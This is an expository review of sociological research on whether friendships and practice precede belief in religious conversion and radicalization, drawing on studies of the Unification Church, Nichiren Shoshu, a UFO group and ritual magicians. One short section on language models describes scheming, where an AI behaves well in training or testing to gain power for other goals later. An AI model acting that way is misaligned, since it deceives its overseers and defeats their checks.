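# Whether practice and group ties come before ideology in conversion and radicalization

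## What it means for practice and group ties to come before belief

Religious conversion is a change from one view of the world to another, and political radicalization is a movement towards extremist beliefs, extremist action or both. Sociologists who have spent time inside small religious groups and protest movements have often reported that newcomers first make friends in a group, then start to act as its members do, and only later come to hold its doctrine. Most people picture a different order, in which someone is convinced by a message and then joins the people who preach it. The order matters to anyone trying to win a person over or back, because it bears on whether to focus on the group's arguments or on the person's social ties.

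In *Becoming a World-Saver*, the American sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) describe a graduate student they call Lester. He was 25, had dropped out of a Lutheran seminary and was losing interest in his linguistics degree when he met Miss Lee. She was the middle-aged missionary of a small Korean movement whose founder claimed to be the Lord of the Second Advent. The names are pseudonyms, and later writers identify the group as the early Unification Church. Lester became strongly attached to Miss Lee and turned his life over to her. Among her followers, this usually meant living in a shared house, paying one's wages into a common fund and spending every free hour looking for new converts. For some weeks afterwards he kept finding flaws in the doctrine. Late in this period he told an observer that he had "not entirely reconciled" it with his intellect, though Miss Lee kept answering his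 questions.

On the ordinary view, Lester should have settled his doubts before committing himself. Balch (1980), in *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult*, found the same assumption in talk of brainwashing, which explains a recruit's odd new conduct "as if minds must be altered to change behavior". The view has some support. According to CREST's *How beliefs may come and go*, an article from a British research centre on security threats, people who join closed and doctrinally strict groups often say that ideas drew them in, above all the idea of making the world a better place, and some of them are surely right about why they joined.

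### Joining, saying and believing

Comparing the two accounts requires separate terms for a person's ties, acts and beliefs. Affiliation means having a tie to a group through friends, relatives or membership, whatever one believes. An affective bond is a tie of friendship, kinship or love to someone in the group. Practice is doing what members do, such as chanting, praying, marching, or dressing or speaking as they do. Ideology, or doctrine in religion, is the explicit set of claims and aims that a group uses to explain the world and justify its actions.

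Researchers have often used "recruitment" and "conversion" for the same event. The entry on conversion in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society notes that students of social movements use "recruitment" to mean participation in a group, whereas "conversion" refers more to beliefs. Conversion, or coming to see the world in the group's terms, may follow recruitment, precede it or never happen.

In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) argue that conversion requires more than a new opinion or two: it changes a person's "universe of discourse", the broad framework of shared meanings within which he or she interprets experience. They also object that many studies, including Lofland and Stark's, treat anyone who belongs to an unusual religious group as a convert, even though people can take part in rituals without adopting the values behind them. This objection matters here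 because a study that equates joining with conversion cannot show whether either happens without the other.

The charge seems a little hard on Lofland and Stark, who counted people as converts only if they professed the group's beliefs and its core members accepted the profession as sincere. They then distinguished verbal converts, who professed the doctrine but took no active part in the group's work, from total converts, who also showed their commitment in deeds. Every core member regarded the four verbal converts as converts, but the core members thought several others who professed the doctrine just as openly were insincere.

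Belief can also outlast membership. One newly married student was torn between the group and his wife, who felt ashamed to be at its gatherings. Before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and he lost the last of his belief only months later. Balch saw the opposite, participation without conviction, in a group that expected to leave the Earth by UFO. He joined it in 1975 without telling its members that he was studying them. The woman the group had paired with him spoke at meetings as if she received messages from a higher level, but she confessed to him that she never felt she was getting through.

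"Ties and practice first" therefore makes two claims, that ties come before belief and that practice does. Evidence for the first does not establish the second. Miss Lee's five earliest American converts came to her through a chain of neighbours, spouses and workmates, and they professed her doctrine many months before they gave her all their time and possessions. Their friendships came before their belief, but they professed that belief before they took up most of the practice. Lester's commitment, on the other hand, came before his belief.

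### Order, cause and justification

Even a well-documented order of events can support different conclusions, the most modest of which is that ties and practice come earlier than belief. To check this, a researcher needs dated observations of whom the same person knew, what she did and what she thought at each stage. Lester's remark is good evidence of this kind, because an observer heard it while Lester still had doubts. Miss Lee's account of her conversion in Korea is weaker, because she was looking back as the movement's missionary when she recalled feeling happy and alive among the founder's followers at a time when she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Converts tell their stories in the light of their new belief, and McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how a sociologist can then use those stories to explain the change.

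The stronger, causal claim is that ties and practice produce the belief, so the person would not have come to hold it without them. Evidence that the belief came first would refute this claim, but evidence that it came later would not establish it. Establishing it requires comparing people who were alike at the start but differed in their ties or practice, ideally because chance or an experimenter assigned the difference. In a rough comparison by Lofland and Stark, people who accepted the doctrine but saw little of the core group remained spectators, while those in daily contact with it became workers for the cause. But the keener ones may have sought out the contact. The comparison is also better evidence of how assent turned into commitment than of where the assent came from.

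One contrary case can weaken the claim that a certain kind of tie is always necessary for conversion more than many favourable cases can support it. In *Seekers and Saucers*, an earlier study of the UFO group, Balch and Taylor (1977) report what they call a puzzling finding that affective ties between converts and existing members seemed unnecessary for conversion. The weaker claim that such ties make conversion more likely could still be true.

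An explanatory claim holds that a belief, once acquired, makes sense of and justifies what the person was already doing. The evidence for it is that the reasons someone gives change while their conduct stays much the same. If a woman goes on a march because her sister asked her to, and two years later says that she marches because the law is unjust, she has acquired a justification for an old practice, and may well have acquired a sincere conviction too. Lofland and Stark describe a newly converted soldier who wrote to his family about the movement and whose mother wrote back calling him a fanatic. He was deeply hurt, and then came to see the hurt as a small share of the rejection that Jesus had suffered. He already held the doctrine by then, so the episode shows how a belief can justify the hardship of belonging, but not how he came to believe.

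An invented case shows how the temporal claim can be true while the causal one is false. Suppose a man starts going to a socialist club because his cousin goes. He sells the club's newspaper on Saturdays but never reads it. A year later the factory where he works closes, and within a month he holds the views printed in the newspaper. His ties came first, then practice, then belief. But suppose also that workmates who had never been to the club, but were otherwise like him, adopted the same views in the same month and in the same proportion as those who had. The closure would then account for the belief, and the club would have had little effect. The explanatory claim would still be true of him if he told his cousin that he sells the newspaper because workers must organize.

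A researcher who followed only this man, however carefully, would probably get the cause wrong. Researchers can learn the order of events by closely observing a few converts, but they can't easily learn what would have happened if one of those events had not occurred.

### A general outlook and a specific doctrine

Whether belief came late also depends on which belief is meant. According to Lofland and Stark, everyone who later joined Miss Lee's group already believed that spirits from an active supernatural realm intervene in the material world and that everything in the universe exists for a purpose. Their beliefs were seldom more specific, and most expected some vague New Age to arrive gradually. At conversion they adopted the group's belief that God would impose the millennium on Earth by 1967 and that those who joined early would hold the best places in it. Lofland and Stark conclude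 that converts' old beliefs had to partly fit the new ones, but only at this very general level. Several traits that might seem important, including a fundamentalist Christian background, were far from universal among the future converts.

The UFO group Balch studied shows the same gap. Its recruits were mostly spiritual seekers, used to circles where people considered reincarnation and psychic contact with other planets possible. When Balch asked former members which part of the group's message had been hardest to accept, most named the journey to heaven by spaceship. They had arrived thinking such a thing might conceivably be true, but not yet believing it.

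The same distinction applies to politics. A young man may resent his government for years before he meets anyone who tells him he has a duty to attack it. A researcher who asks him about his resentment will find that ideology came before his friends in the movement, while one who asks about the duty to attack will find that the friends came first. Both would be correct. Some of the disagreement about whether ideology comes first probably arises this way, and it would shrink if researchers stated how specific a belief they meant.

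Groups also differ in how much they change a recruit. The sociologist Richard Travisano reserved "conversion" for a radical reorganization of identity and meaning, and used "alternation" for a milder change that stayed close to what the person already knew. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, sorted ten religious groups by this distinction, and then by whether joining broke sharply with members' earlier social roles, for instance in the family or at work. The two sortings agree for six groups and disagree for four. Joining the UFO group or a commune of young evangelical Christians broke sharply with members' earlier roles but changed their outlook rather little. In the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement, and in an occult church, members came to see the world quite differently but mostly kept their ordinary roles.

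Those four exceptions are tentative. Greil and Rudy relied on other people's field reports, which often lacked detail, and they say that the degree of identity change was the hardest thing to classify. They also doubt that a single classification can fit a whole group. In one of their ten cases, a fundamentalist Christian group called Crusade House, joining drastically changed the behaviour of only about half of the converts.

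### Radicalization in thought and in action

Research on political violence also distinguishes believing from taking part. *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* recounts that many of the frameworks scholars proposed after September 11, 2001, assumed, in line with the ordinary picture, that ideology causes radicalization and that radicalization leads to terrorism. In *The trouble with radicalization*, Neumann (2013) argues that the word "radicalization" is ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean cognitive radicalization, the adoption of extremist beliefs, while others mean behavioural radicalization, a movement into extremist action. He attributes much of the scholarly disagreement to this ambiguity.

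Official language tends to follow the cognitive model. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review of risk factors, starts from the European Union's 2005 definition, which refers to people embracing opinions, views and ideas that "could" lead to terrorism. The review emphasises "could" because the opinions need not lead there. Its protocol adds that the EU defines recruitment to terrorism separately, as soliciting someone to take part in an offence or to join a group. The choice of definition affects policy. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, the plan for another systematic review, points out that programmes based on the cognitive model usually have a broader focus than those that aim only to prevent violence.

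Behavioural radicalization covers more than violence. *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* also counts spreading propaganda, raising funds, recruiting and seeking power through elections, much of which is legal. Crone (2016) points out that people on the path to violence must also become physically able to fight, which they do not learn by agreeing with an ideology. Theories centred on ideas tend to leave out this physical change.

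The protocol for the risk-factor review puts the share of people with radical attitudes who ever engage in radical behaviour at "arguably less than 1%". This is evidence against the idea that extremist belief normally leads to action, but it does not show the order of events among the few who do act. The share could be under one per cent whether all of them had held the ideology for years beforehand or none had. Finding the order requires starting with the people who acted and working out what they believed, and whom they knew, before they did so.

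### The same question about language models

A related question, whether habits can come before goals, has come up in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. A language model is a computer program that produces text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to a target, which in the first and longest stage is usually the next word in a huge collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples or rewards. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, a person or another program scores what the model does, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training can leave a model with habits, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way in certain contexts, whether or not a goal lies behind them. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which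 an AI system behaves well in training or testing in order to gain power to pursue other goals later. Scheming requires a goal, and the analogy with converts suggests one way a model could acquire it. The habits would form first, and later the model would form a single explicit goal that explains many of them and also guides behaviour in cases they did not cover. A model has no friends or relatives in a movement, so the analogy rests mainly on the effects of practice.

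## Joining through friends and relatives

According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the most often cited model of conversion comes from Lofland and Stark's study of Miss Lee's group. Miss Lee settled in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and gained five fully committed converts in two years. Two of them were women who left their husbands and children, which turned local clergymen and public opinion against the group. In December 1960 the group moved to a large West Coast city, and by the end of 1964 it had more than 150 adherents.

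Lofland and Stark observed the group from within between early 1962 and mid-1963, and less closely for another year. They also interviewed the converts' relatives, acquaintances and workmates, and people who had taken some interest in the doctrine but not accepted it. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts, and they had full information on everything their model covers for 15 of them. They thought each of the model's seven conditions was necessary for conversion, and all seven together were apparently sufficient.

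### The seven conditions

Three of the conditions describe people before they met the group. Future converts felt an acute and lasting tension, usually over some frustrated ambition. They looked to religion for an answer and knew little about psychiatric or political explanations of their troubles. They had also given up on the conventional churches and begun to search elsewhere. Elmer, one of the first five converts, hoped to become a learned man and an inventor. He had failed at college twice, worked in a plywood factory and subscribed to magazines about flying saucers and the occult. One former soldier who never converted moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide whether to adopt a religious or a psychiatric explanation of his problems.

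The other four conditions concern the period around first contact. The person met the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town, a business failure or the end of a course of study. They already had an emotional bond with a member or soon formed one. People outside the group who might have objected were absent, distant or unaware. One German immigrant, who was strongly attached to his mother, did not write to her about the movement until months after he had accepted its doctrine, and she disowned him.

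These six conditions were enough to make someone a verbal convert. The seventh, daily contact with committed members, turned verbal converts into total converts. The German immigrant's older sister resisted steady pressure for about 11 months before she moved from her own apartment into the group's shared house. Within two months of moving in, she went from rather lukewarm belief to complete dedication.

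Lofland and Stark compare the conditions to a funnel that lets fewer and fewer people through. They say the order may vary, and a friendship may exist for years before it becomes relevant to conversion. But they also say that people grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even far-fetched, so that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

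They support this claim with the chain of neighbours, spouses and workmates through which the first five converts came to Miss Lee. Later converts also followed friendships, or made friends with members before converting. Sometimes the bond formed very quickly. A young housewife at a religious retreat felt intense love for Lester, the former seminarian, before she had spoken to him. Lester had gone there to find recruits, and the group recruited mainly by posing as seekers at religious gatherings. Its members were therefore making friends in places where many people already shared their general outlook.

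Lofland and Stark report that all their data conform to their model, but they built the model from the same small set of converts, so the fit does not independently test it. They also mention, without saying how many, that quite a few romantic attachments between members and outsiders did not lead to conversion. Bonds might therefore lead to conversion only rarely, even if every conversion involved one.

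### Recruits to a Buddhist movement

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on a much larger group, the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu. Its members chant a phrase praising the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, in front of a small sacred scroll, and expect material and spiritual benefits from doing so. By its own count, the movement grew from fewer than 500 American followers in 1960, nearly all of them Japanese women married to American soldiers, to more than 200,000 by the end of the 1970s, most of them not Japanese. Unlike Miss Lee's followers, members did not live communally.

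Snow joined one of the movement's local cells as a nominal convert and went to meetings about three nights a week for a year and a half. He told some members that he was a sociologist, but others did not know. He and Phillips also drew a random sample of 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, six for each month from 1966 to 1974, except for two years of issues they could not get. Their figures on how people joined and what they had been like beforehand come from 330 of these testimonies, because the other 174 lacked some of that information.

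Friends had recruited 190 of the 330 and relatives another 80, together 82 per cent. Strangers had recruited the other 18 per cent. The pattern was much the same among the 15 most active members of Snow's own cell. Friends or acquaintances had recruited ten, a husband or wife two, another relative one, and strangers two. Snow and Phillips concluded from Snow's observations that people recruited on the street converted only if they later formed a bond with someone in the cell.

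The testimonies gave much less support to the idea that converts start out with a religious outlook. Only 22 per cent of the 330 had been searching for a religion or had seen the supernatural as the key to their problems. Another 35 per cent had turned to drugs, alcohol, diet, exercise or the like, 12 per cent to psychotherapy or similar methods, and 10 per cent to politics. The remaining 21 per cent were mostly self-described hippies and drifters. One 23-year-old woman had considered herself a political revolutionary until she joined.

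Of the seven conditions, Snow and Phillips kept only the affective bond and intensive interaction as essential. They doubted the evidence for earlier tension partly because some converts said they had discovered their problems only after joining. They also found that members did not need to loosen their ties to outsiders, and that the movement encouraged them to strengthen those ties because every friend, relative and colleague was a possible recruit. They suggested that Miss Lee's group differed on this point because a communal group demands more of its members and a group with a bad reputation has more to fear from members' families.

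The person who brought in a newcomer usually became responsible for them. This "Junior Group Leader" answered questions, took the newcomer to meetings and on recruiting trips, and visited them at home to help with the chanting. Members often heard that a newcomer who lost this tie would probably drift away. The same person therefore supplied the tie, explained the doctrine and supervised the practice, so it is very hard to tell from these data which of the three did most to produce belief.

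The 82 per cent figure shows only how committed members had joined. The people in the sample had been members for 20 months on average, and their testimonies appeared in a newspaper that the movement used for recruiting. The sample leaves out the friends who declined, so it doesn't show that a friend was more likely to join than a stranger. Four and a half times as many people joined through friends and relatives as through strangers, but if members had approached ten friends or relatives for each stranger, the strangers would have been more than twice as likely to join.

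### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy checked the seven conditions against ten case studies, including the two just described. Affective bonds seemed important in all but two of the groups, the Mormons and the UFO group that Balch and Taylor studied. Greil and Rudy discounted the Mormon case because its researchers gave no evidence that the recruits had changed their outlook.

Greil and Rudy write that all ten groups had intensive interaction, but their table has no evidence of this for the Mormons. The UFO group fits only loosely. Its leaders discouraged members from spending much time together, and Greil and Rudy include it because it demanded very high commitment. Without these two, eight groups had intensive interaction, the same number as for affective bonds.

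The results for prior belief are harder to interpret. Greil and Rudy write that every study but one found some disposition to accept the group's ideology before contact with it, but their table shows two groups without any, the Mormons and Nichiren Shoshu, and seems to give two others half marks. In the Levites, a group that had split from the Mormons, over 95 per cent of study participants had looked at their problems in religious terms beforehand. In the occult congregation that Greil and Rudy call the Church of the Sun, two thirds of members had read at least one book on the occult. Greil and Rudy also doubt Snow and Phillips's result, because the measures used were unlikely to detect a disposition towards Nichiren Shoshu's ideas. This objection seems fair, since a self-described hippie in 1968 might well have been open to Eastern religion, but Snow and Phillips's categories would not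 have counted that as a religious outlook.

If the half marks count, prior disposition appears in eight of the ten groups, as many as affective bonds. But Greil and Rudy call bonds and interaction indispensable and advise against making too much of prior disposition. They argue that it is unsurprising if people join religions that make sense to them, and that a determined researcher can find some overlap between almost any two worldviews. Where joining changes a person's outlook only slightly, the old and new beliefs are similar by definition.

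These reasons make the finding unsurprising, but it still bears on the order of events. If people mostly join groups whose ideas already make sense to them, then they partly agreed with the group before joining. A more serious problem is that any determined researcher could find such overlap, because a disposition defined loosely enough will turn up in everyone, including people who never join.

The comparison also suggests that the importance of friends depends on how a group is organized. Groups that let members keep their jobs and families can recruit through the people their members already know. Stigmatized groups that take over their members' lives have fewer such connections, and Greil and Rudy found that recruits to these groups were more likely to be already looking for a religion. But a finding that holds for eight out of ten groups may still not hold for many of their members.

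### Mormons, Catholic Pentecostals and people who did not join

In 1980 the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published "Networks of Faith", a study of recruitment through personal ties. According to a summary of their findings in the blog post *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), the Mormon church recruits mainly through ordinary members who form close relationships with non-Mormons, rather than through its missionaries. Written advice told members to play down or avoid religion while a friendship was forming, and to mention only later that they were Mormons.

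Where members followed this advice, they became friends with newcomers before making the case for Mormonism to them. But the advice is only evidence of what members were supposed to do, and they may have chosen friends who were already religious. McClenon's encyclopedia article, in *Affective Commitment*, also reports that personal bonds played a significant part in the spread of Mormonism and of the charismatic or Pentecostal movement among American Catholics.

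Early Mormon history has examples for both sides. In *The Basis of Mormon Success*, Stark (1998) describes how six young men founded the church in April 1830 and others, mostly their relatives and closest friends, joined within days. By September the church had 62 members. Later that year missionaries in Ohio converted Sidney Rigdon, a preacher who had just broken with another church, and he brought in more than a hundred of his congregation. These converts had a tie to Rigdon, but they had also been listening to him preach.

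In 1837, four missionaries landed in Liverpool and began preaching publicly in the mill town of Preston. By the end of the year they had baptized several hundred people, few of whom can have known them before they arrived. By the end of 1850, Britain had 30,747 Mormons, about six in ten of the church's members. Stark attributes this success to the poverty of the new industrial towns, the churches' hostility to the working class and the prospect of a better life in America. Many later converts may have followed friends or relatives into the church, but the mission had to begin among strangers, and it grew quickly.

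Stark also argues that people choosing a new religion prefer one that lets them keep most of what they have already learned. Someone raised as a Christian can become a Mormon and keep the Bible, adding the Book of Mormon to it, but would have to put the Bible aside to join Hare Krishna and start again with the Bhagavad Gita. If Stark is right, most converts to Mormonism in Christian countries agree with much of it before any Mormon befriends them.

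Most of the studies described so far looked only at people who joined. Max Heirich's 1977 study of Catholic Pentecostals also included a matched sample of people outside the movement, so he could check whether converts had been different. Many of the Pentecostals reported high levels of stress before joining, but according to Greil and Rudy, the comparison group reported about as much. A researcher who had interviewed only the converts could easily have concluded that stress caused conversion. The same mistake is possible with friendship, since most people have friends, so studies need to check whether converts had more friends in the movement than similar people who stayed out.

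Two studies of the Unification Church come closer to answering this question because they included people who attended the church's workshops but did not join. Greil and Rudy report that Marc Galanter found more outside affiliations among those who left than among those who joined. This fits Lofland and Stark's claim that outside attachments hold people back from joining. But the joiners also had a stronger need to belong, so the two groups differed in disposition as well as in ties. Eileen Barker found that converts differed in several aspects of thinking and feeling from both people who attended a workshop without joining and people with no connection to the church.

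Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, examined data on a variety of new religions and found that social networks were not the main source of first contact in every group. He adds that recruitment patterns change over a movement's life, and that researchers tend to miss this because they usually study a group at a single time.

### Whether friends persuade or only pass on the news

Even where most recruits come through friends, they may have joined without changing their minds. Friends tend to resemble each other, so members' friends are more likely than other people to agree with the group already. Members' friends are also more likely to hear about the group, and people can't join a small group they don't know exists.

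Suppose that in a town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 have each come to believe through private reading that everyone has lived before and can recover the memories by meditating. Fifty people form a group to do this together. Each member tells ten friends about it, and no two members tell the same friend, so 500 people hear of the group this way. Because friends are alike, 164 of the 500 already hold the belief. The group also puts up posters, which another 400 people read, and 36 of these already hold the belief. Every believer who hears of the group joins, and nobody else does.

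The group gains 200 recruits, 164 of them (82 per cent) through friends. That is the same share as in Snow and Phillips's sample, but here every recruit held the belief beforehand. Their friends only told them about the group and did not persuade them of its beliefs.

In this town, personal contact also has a much higher success rate than advertising. About 33 per cent of the friends joined, compared with 9 per cent of those who read a poster. Neither friendship nor the poster persuaded anybody, and the gap arises entirely because members' friends resembled them. A researcher with these two figures might wrongly conclude that friendship is over three times as persuasive as a poster. The 82 per cent could have arisen even if members' friends had not resembled them. If the members had instead told 1,640 people who were no more likely than anyone else in the town to hold the belief, about 164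 of them would still have joined.

Snow and Phillips write that an affective bond can carry information, make the message more credible, and increase the pressure to take it seriously. Only the last two effects involve persuasion, and the percentage recruited through friends does not show whether friends persuaded recruits or only informed them.

Some of Miss Lee's first converts seem to have been alike. Merwin, Elmer's friend and workmate, described himself as an agnostic and was interested in the occult, an interest Lofland and Stark say Elmer had developed in him. Their friendship had already given the two men a similar outlook when Miss Lee arrived. Later converts' close friends outside the group were also often seekers, who encouraged them to keep looking into the group.

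In the invented town, however, nobody's belief changes between making a friend and joining, whereas Miss Lee's recruits disagreed with the doctrine after they had formed the tie, and in some cases an observer heard them say so. Resemblance can explain the general outlook they already shared with members, but it can hardly explain why they later accepted the specific doctrine. At least among the converts whom Lofland and Stark observed closely, the tie came before belief in that doctrine, though this order alone does not show that the tie produced the belief.

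### A group that recruited strangers

The UFO group is close to the opposite case, because its recruits almost never had a close bond with a member when they joined. Its leaders were a middle-aged man and woman who called themselves Bo and Peep. Balch and Taylor travelled with the group for seven weeks and later interviewed 31 people who had left. In the autumn of 1975, about 35 people joined after a single public meeting in Oregon. Bo and Peep seldom gave anyone more than a week to decide, and most recruits had spent less than six hours with them or their followers before joining.

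The procedure gave people little chance to form friendships. Speakers usually presented the message in 15 or 20 minutes and took questions, and anyone interested could come to a second meeting the next day. People who wanted to join then had to make their own way to a camp. Once, the directions were left in the postcode book of a post office 800 miles away, and nine recruits had four days to get there. All nine reached the camp on time. Inside the group, each member had an assigned partner, but the leaders discouraged friendships because they considered them too human.

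Balch and Taylor argue that a shared outlook explains much of the recruitment usually attributed to personal bonds. Most recruits came from a loose network of spiritual seekers, and one described the message as "like the next logical step". Friends encouraged many of them, and even sceptical friends and relatives rarely tried to stop them. Recruits also tended to have little to give up. One man listed his record collection, his tools and his girlfriend, and said he had given up such things before.

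Some recruits did have social ties, though these were to other seekers. A boy of 14 joined with his parents. A meeting in northern Arizona produced nine recruits, eight of whom came from a town of fewer than 500 people, so some of the eight probably knew each other. The case also does not show that doctrine came first. Few recruits were fully convinced when they heard the message, and many continued to act as believers while they doubted.

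Snow and Phillips reply that the UFO group is no exception to their rule, because its members never converted. They had a metaphysical view of the world before they met Bo and Peep, and they kept it. Balch and Taylor largely agree, and suggest that recruits may need strong support from existing members only when they have to replace one set of beliefs with a very different one. If so, conversion may require an affective bond, but recruitment does not, even to a group that asks people to leave their homes and jobs. Greil and Rudy's tables fit this suggestion. They classed five of their ten groups as cases of real conversion, and affective bonds were important in all five. The two groups without such bonds were among the other five, where members' outlook changed less.

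## Acting as a member before believing

Most recruits to the UFO group had no friends in it, yet they talked and behaved like members almost as soon as they arrived. Balch observed this during seven weeks in the group, when he joined in almost everything its members did, including recruiting. He later interviewed 36 people who had left, and told them about his research. He concedes that hiding it from the group was questionable, but says he would probably never have written the paper otherwise, because most of what made him doubt the popular view of conversion emerged only while he was posing as a member.

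The group's leaders, Bo and Peep, claimed to be the two witnesses of the Book of Revelation. They expected to die as martyrs within weeks, rise from the dead and leave by UFO for a heaven they called the Next Level. Nearly 200 people, aged 14 to 75, gave up their families, jobs and belongings to go with them. Bo and Peep taught that overcoming these attachments would gradually transform their followers' bodies, which would become indestructible when they boarded the UFO.

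### Learning to behave like a member

Balch uses role theory to explain what he saw. In sociology, a role is what people expect of anyone in a certain position, and a person can learn to do it without changing in character or opinion. Bo and Peep told audiences that the group had no rules, but they gave members a fairly specific list of guidelines, and most followed it closely. Members avoided sex, drugs, singing and idle talk about the past. They stayed close to their assigned partners all day and were never apart for more than 20 minutes. For several hours a day they sat quietly with their eyes closed, "tuning in" to beings at the Next Level.

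They also learned a vocabulary. A "vehicle" was a car or a human body. Members said "I had a hit" before reporting a message from the Next Level, and "it may be a spirit, but" before giving an opinion that others might think too human. Nine other recruits arrived on the same day as Balch, and he could not tell them from the established members because they were already using the group's stock phrases, although nobody had yet had time to indoctrinate them. He could pick out newcomers by their mistakes only after he knew the vocabulary himself. His partner spent her first evening going from campsite to campsite, asking what rules she would have to follow.

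Some of this language made ordinary experiences sound supernatural. Members learned to treat hunches and stray thoughts as messages. One man said that a being at the Next Level spoke to him as clearly as he was speaking to his listener, but later admitted to Balch that he heard no words. A 19-year-old woman said she could see a glow around people undergoing the transformation. Balch remarks that either he was glowing too, despite his disbelief, or she was speaking metaphorically.

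Members could also seem tuned in when they were not. Balch's partner never felt that she was getting through, but she played her part so well that her departure shocked the others. The day before one of the group's largest public meetings, the couple due to present the message left camp to tune in but went to a Robert Redford film instead. After the meeting they ran the camp for new recruits, although the woman later said that by then she no longer believed in Bo and Peep. Her partner, who had a reputation as one of the most "tuned in" members, kept piano-tuning tools in his car in case the resurrection never happened and he had to go back to work.

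Doubters kept up the performance partly because they had given away nearly everything they owned and told their relatives why. One man of 58, who had left his wife and home, decided when he reached the camp that he was "at the mercy of a bunch of flakes", but he stayed for a while because he had made it too hard to go back. Playing the part also kept doubters' options open in case Bo and Peep turned out to be right. And because the guidelines discouraged open questioning, each doubter saw mostly the confident behaviour of everyone else. Balch says this behaviour often misled him too.

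He concludes that recruits first change their behaviour by adopting a role. Conviction usually develops later and fluctuates, and in many members it never becomes firm. One man said his faith alternated between "murkiness and light", and he stayed for more than a year afterwards.

Balch's observations show convincingly that people can act like believers without believing, but much less clearly that acting like believers brought anyone to believe. He watched people take up the role at once, and some members confessed their doubts to him at the time. However, seven weeks gave him little chance to see anyone pass from doubt to settled belief. His interviewees had all left the group, so they had probably doubted more than the people who stayed.

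Most of the recruits were already spiritual seekers, and those who gave away their possessions on the chance that the message was true must have thought it at least possible. They practiced before they were convinced of the specific doctrine, but they already had a general readiness to believe when they started.

### The Unification Church and Hare Krishna

By the late 1970s Miss Lee's small group had become a well-known movement, the Unification Church, and critics were accusing it of brainwashing. In *Just a Few Years Seem Like a Lifetime*, Bromley and Shupe (1979) offered role theory as an alternative to explanations that begin with a recruit's motives. They point out that researchers usually attribute alienation only to people who join unconventional religions, which suggests that a researcher's opinion of the religion influences the diagnosis. On their account, first contact with a group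 is only a starting point, and the recruit's own inclinations and encouragement from peers lead to further involvement. Recruits' behaviour changed dramatically when they became active members, but Bromley and Shupe, like Balch, warn against treating this visible change as a psychological conversion.

Scholars made a similar claim about the International Society for Krishna Consciousness, or Hare Krishna movement, which the Indian teacher Bhaktivedanta Swami founded in New York in 1966. Its members chant the god Krishna's names and eat vegetarian food that they have first offered to him. According to Greil and Rudy, J. Stillson Judah's early study of the movement, *Hare Krishna and the Counterculture* (1974), suggested that people may become committed to taking part long before they really understand or accept the ideology. But Greil and Rudy also class Judah's converts among those who leaned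 towards the group's ideas before meeting it, so here too it was belief in the group's specific doctrines that came late.

De Backer (2016), who had been a Hare Krishna monk for more than 23 years, reached much the same view in *Conversion and Ritualisation* from long interviews with Westerners who had joined the movement. In his account, discontent with society or their own lives often sets people looking for something simpler. They come across the movement's rituals, perhaps at the Sunday feast that temples hold for visitors, and wonder what the rituals mean. They take up the practice, feel that it improves their lives and usually study the philosophy only afterwards. Skill in the daily rites then helps determine how far they rise in the organization.

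De Backer also writes that members keep a distance from former friends largely because of the restrictions imposed by the daily rites. A new member who can no longer eat or drink with old friends will probably see less of them and more of other members. If so, practice can help create the strong bonds inside the group that Lofland and Stark counted among the causes of conversion.

De Backer's evidence is limited because he shares the members' faith and relied on their memories. The movement teaches that chanting is the easiest way to develop love for God, so members who say their faith grew out of chanting are confirming its teaching. Many of them also denied that they had exchanged one belief for another. De Backer still considers himself a Christian, and a better one than before, and he cites fieldwork at a Belgian temple whose members said conversion had deepened something that already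 existed. For such people, practice may have added a new interpretation to an old faith without replacing it.

### How practice could make a doctrine believable

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal recommended practice as a route to belief in the *Pensées*, a collection of his notes published in 1670, after his death. He argues that it is reasonable to bet on God's existence, then imagines a reader who accepts the argument but still cannot believe. Pascal advises him to copy people who were once in the same position and began by acting as if they believed. They took holy water and had masses said, and belief followed naturally. Pascal thought that the man's passions were holding him back, and that new habits might help him but more proofs would not. The advice is for someone who already wants to believe and already has an argument for practising.

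The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann gave a much more detailed account in *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989). She had joined groups of mostly educated, middle-class people in England who practised ritual magic, and had done their exercises. Few members had set out to believe in magic. She uses "interpretive drift" to mean the slow, often unnoticed shift in how people interpret events as they become involved in an activity. It consists of three overlapping changes, which need not happen in a strict order.

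One is a change in what people notice and count as evidence. Newcomers learn astrology, the tarot and a system of symbols, and begin to see patterns they would once have missed. Suppose a woman takes part in a ritual for money and a tax refund arrives the next week. Before she joined, she would have called it luck, but now she thinks the ritual may have caused it. If no money arrives, she can draw on several reasons she has learned for why a ritual might fail.

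Her experience changes as well. Magicians practise meditation and visualization, often daily, and with training their mental images become more vivid and their rituals more moving. They begin to have striking experiences that seem to need an explanation, and the group offers one. But such experiences don't force anyone to believe. During her research Luhrmann woke one morning and for a moment saw six druids at her window, and she did not come to believe in magic.

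Third, magicians change how they justify what they do. When sceptics asked whether magic works, some magicians said that it has real effects in the world. Others said that it belongs to a separate reality where ordinary standards of evidence do not apply, that all truth is relative, or that magic is a metaphor with psychological value. These defences are hard to reconcile, yet the same person might use more than one. The practice was more stable than the theory behind it, as one would expect if the theory came later and served mainly to defend the practice.

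Balch's UFO group fits part of this account. Its members learned to interpret hunches as messages, which changed what they counted as evidence. But his partner spent hours tuning in without ever having the experience the others claimed to have, and she left.

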